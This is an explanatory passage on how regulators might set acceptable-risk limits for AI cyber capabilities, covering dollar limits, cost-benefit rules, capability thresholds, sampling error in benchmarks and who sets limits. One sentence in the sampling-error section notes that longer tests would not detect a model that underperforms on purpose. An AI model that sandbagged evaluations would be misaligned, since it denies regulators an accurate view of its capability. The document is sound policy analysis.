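One option is to set a fixed limit on risk. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. British nuclear regulation has two limits, according to Koessler and colleagues. A risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

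A regulator could set such a limit for AI in dollars, for example by deciding that AI-assisted extortion of all kinds should cost the country no more than $250 million a year. If the scenario in the worked example accounted for a fifth of that cost, its share of the limit would be $50 million. The regulator would also have to specify which estimate to compare with the limit, because the ranges are so wide that the same experts' answers could put the scenario under or over it. The middle estimate of $37.5 million is under $50 million, the average of $123 million is well over it, and there is about a 43% chance that the true value exceeds it.

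A cost-benefit rule compares the harm a safeguard would prevent with what the safeguard would cost. Suppose a restriction would remove all of the model's uplift but cost its users $20 million a year in lost benefits. The restriction would not be worthwhile if calculated from the point values, which put the prevented losses at $12.5 million, but it would be if calculated from the averages, which put them at about $43 million. Unlike a fixed limit on harm, this rule accounts for what people gain from AI, but it can allow serious losses for one group because another group benefits more.

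Many industries combine the two. A company must make any risk between an upper and a lower limit "as low as reasonably practicable", and can usually refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a regulator defined "grossly disproportionate" as more than three times the benefit, the company would have to accept the $20 million restriction even if the calculation used the point values. Critics say the principle is vague and can discourage innovation.

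A regulator could instead set a capability threshold some distance below the level it considers dangerous. The Cybench study shows how much that threshold can depend on which experts are consulted. Suppose the regulator wants to act before a criminal group's chance of producing working malware reaches 50%. With straight lines drawn between the average estimates, the chance reaches 50% at a task that takes the fastest human team about four hours and 20 minutes. Group A's estimates alone reach 50% at about three hours and ten minutes, while Group B's never do. To be safe if Group A is right, the regulator could set the threshold at Unbreakable, the two-hour task.

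A safety margin also gives a company time to prepare. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks companies that define risk tiers to estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any they have reached. If the security needed for that tier takes six months to build, the company needs to start at least six months before its models reach it. The Code also calls for a margin to cover gaps in testing and the possibility that someone gets around the safeguards. But a wide margin restricts many models that would have done little harm.

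### Sampling error and two kinds of mistake

A test is only a sample of the tasks a model might attempt, so its score can differ from the model's true success rate by chance. For a true success rate *p* and a test of *n* independent tasks, about 95% of scores fall within this range:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on 50 tasks will usually fall between about 36% and 64%. With 200 tasks, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%, so halving the margin of error requires four times as many tasks. Scores on small tests such as Cybench and BountyBench therefore have wide margins of error.

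Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true success rate of 60%. A model with a rate of 50% is then safe, and one with 65% is dangerous. The table shows how often a regulator would misjudge each.

| Restrictions begin at | Tasks | Chance of restricting the safe model | Chance of clearing the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 50 | 56% | 1% |
| 60% | 200 | 0.3% | 6% |

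Lowering the threshold to 50% almost eliminates one mistake but makes the other very common. A longer test reduces both, but it wouldn't correct for giving the model poor tools or detect a model that underperforms on purpose. Murray and colleagues think errors of this kind could matter more than any other uncertainty in their estimates, because they would affect every scenario at once.

How a regulator should balance the two mistakes depends on what they cost. Let *p* now be the chance that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss from wrongly clearing it and *R* the loss from wrongly restricting it. Restricting has the lower expected cost if:

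*p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*)

If wrongly clearing a model would cost $500 million and wrongly restricting it would cost $50 million, the regulator should restrict it whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above 9%. The regulator would then often restrict models that are probably safe. If both mistakes would cost $50 million, the cut-off rises to 50%.

Wrongly restricting a model can cause harm as well as lost revenue. A model that finds software vulnerabilities can help companies repair them, and if defenders can't use it, some of those vulnerabilities stay unrepaired. Giving vetted customers access while testing continues reduces this harm. It also makes the decision easier to correct, since a regulator can lift the restriction after more tests.

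### Who should choose?

Specialists can estimate the chance that a model is dangerous, but their expertise doesn't tell them how much danger other people should accept. In the extortion example, the AI company earns money from the model while the victims bear most of the losses. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk limits, and suggest that companies start experimenting with limits in the meantime.

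Companies currently make most of these choices. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable. The EU's Code requires signatories to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, say whether governments or other outsiders influence their decisions, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. The Commission can therefore examine the reasoning behind a company's limit.

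Public consultation is another way to involve the people who bear the risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public when it developed its safety goals in the 1980s. Limits can also protect some people more than others. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

### False precision

One criticism of elicited numbers is that they look more exact than they are. A policy document could present the 58% average for the hardest Cybench task as a finding, although it comes from five people, none of whom gave a figure near it. A simulation can make this worse, because thousands of random draws produce a smooth curve but add no information to the few opinions behind it.

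Murray and colleagues reply that predictions worded like "significant uplift" are harder to prove wrong than numerical ones. If a risk model predicts that damage will increase tenfold and losses stay flat, researchers have a reason to revise it. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect security firms to be able to see that rise if it happens.

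A limit expressed in words also requires judgements about likelihood and severity. A company that decides a model gives "no meaningful help" to criminals has judged how many would use it, how often they would succeed and what damage they would do. If the company never writes these judgements down, an outsider can't tell whether it considered the attack unlikely or the damage small.

This is a good argument for producing the numbers, but a weaker one for using them to decide a model's legal status. For now, Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates only to inform decisions. Regulators could also report results in broad bands. In the extortion example, "between $1 million and $1 billion a year" would fairly describe what the experts know and show that the estimate is too imprecise to determine whether the loss is above or below $50 million.
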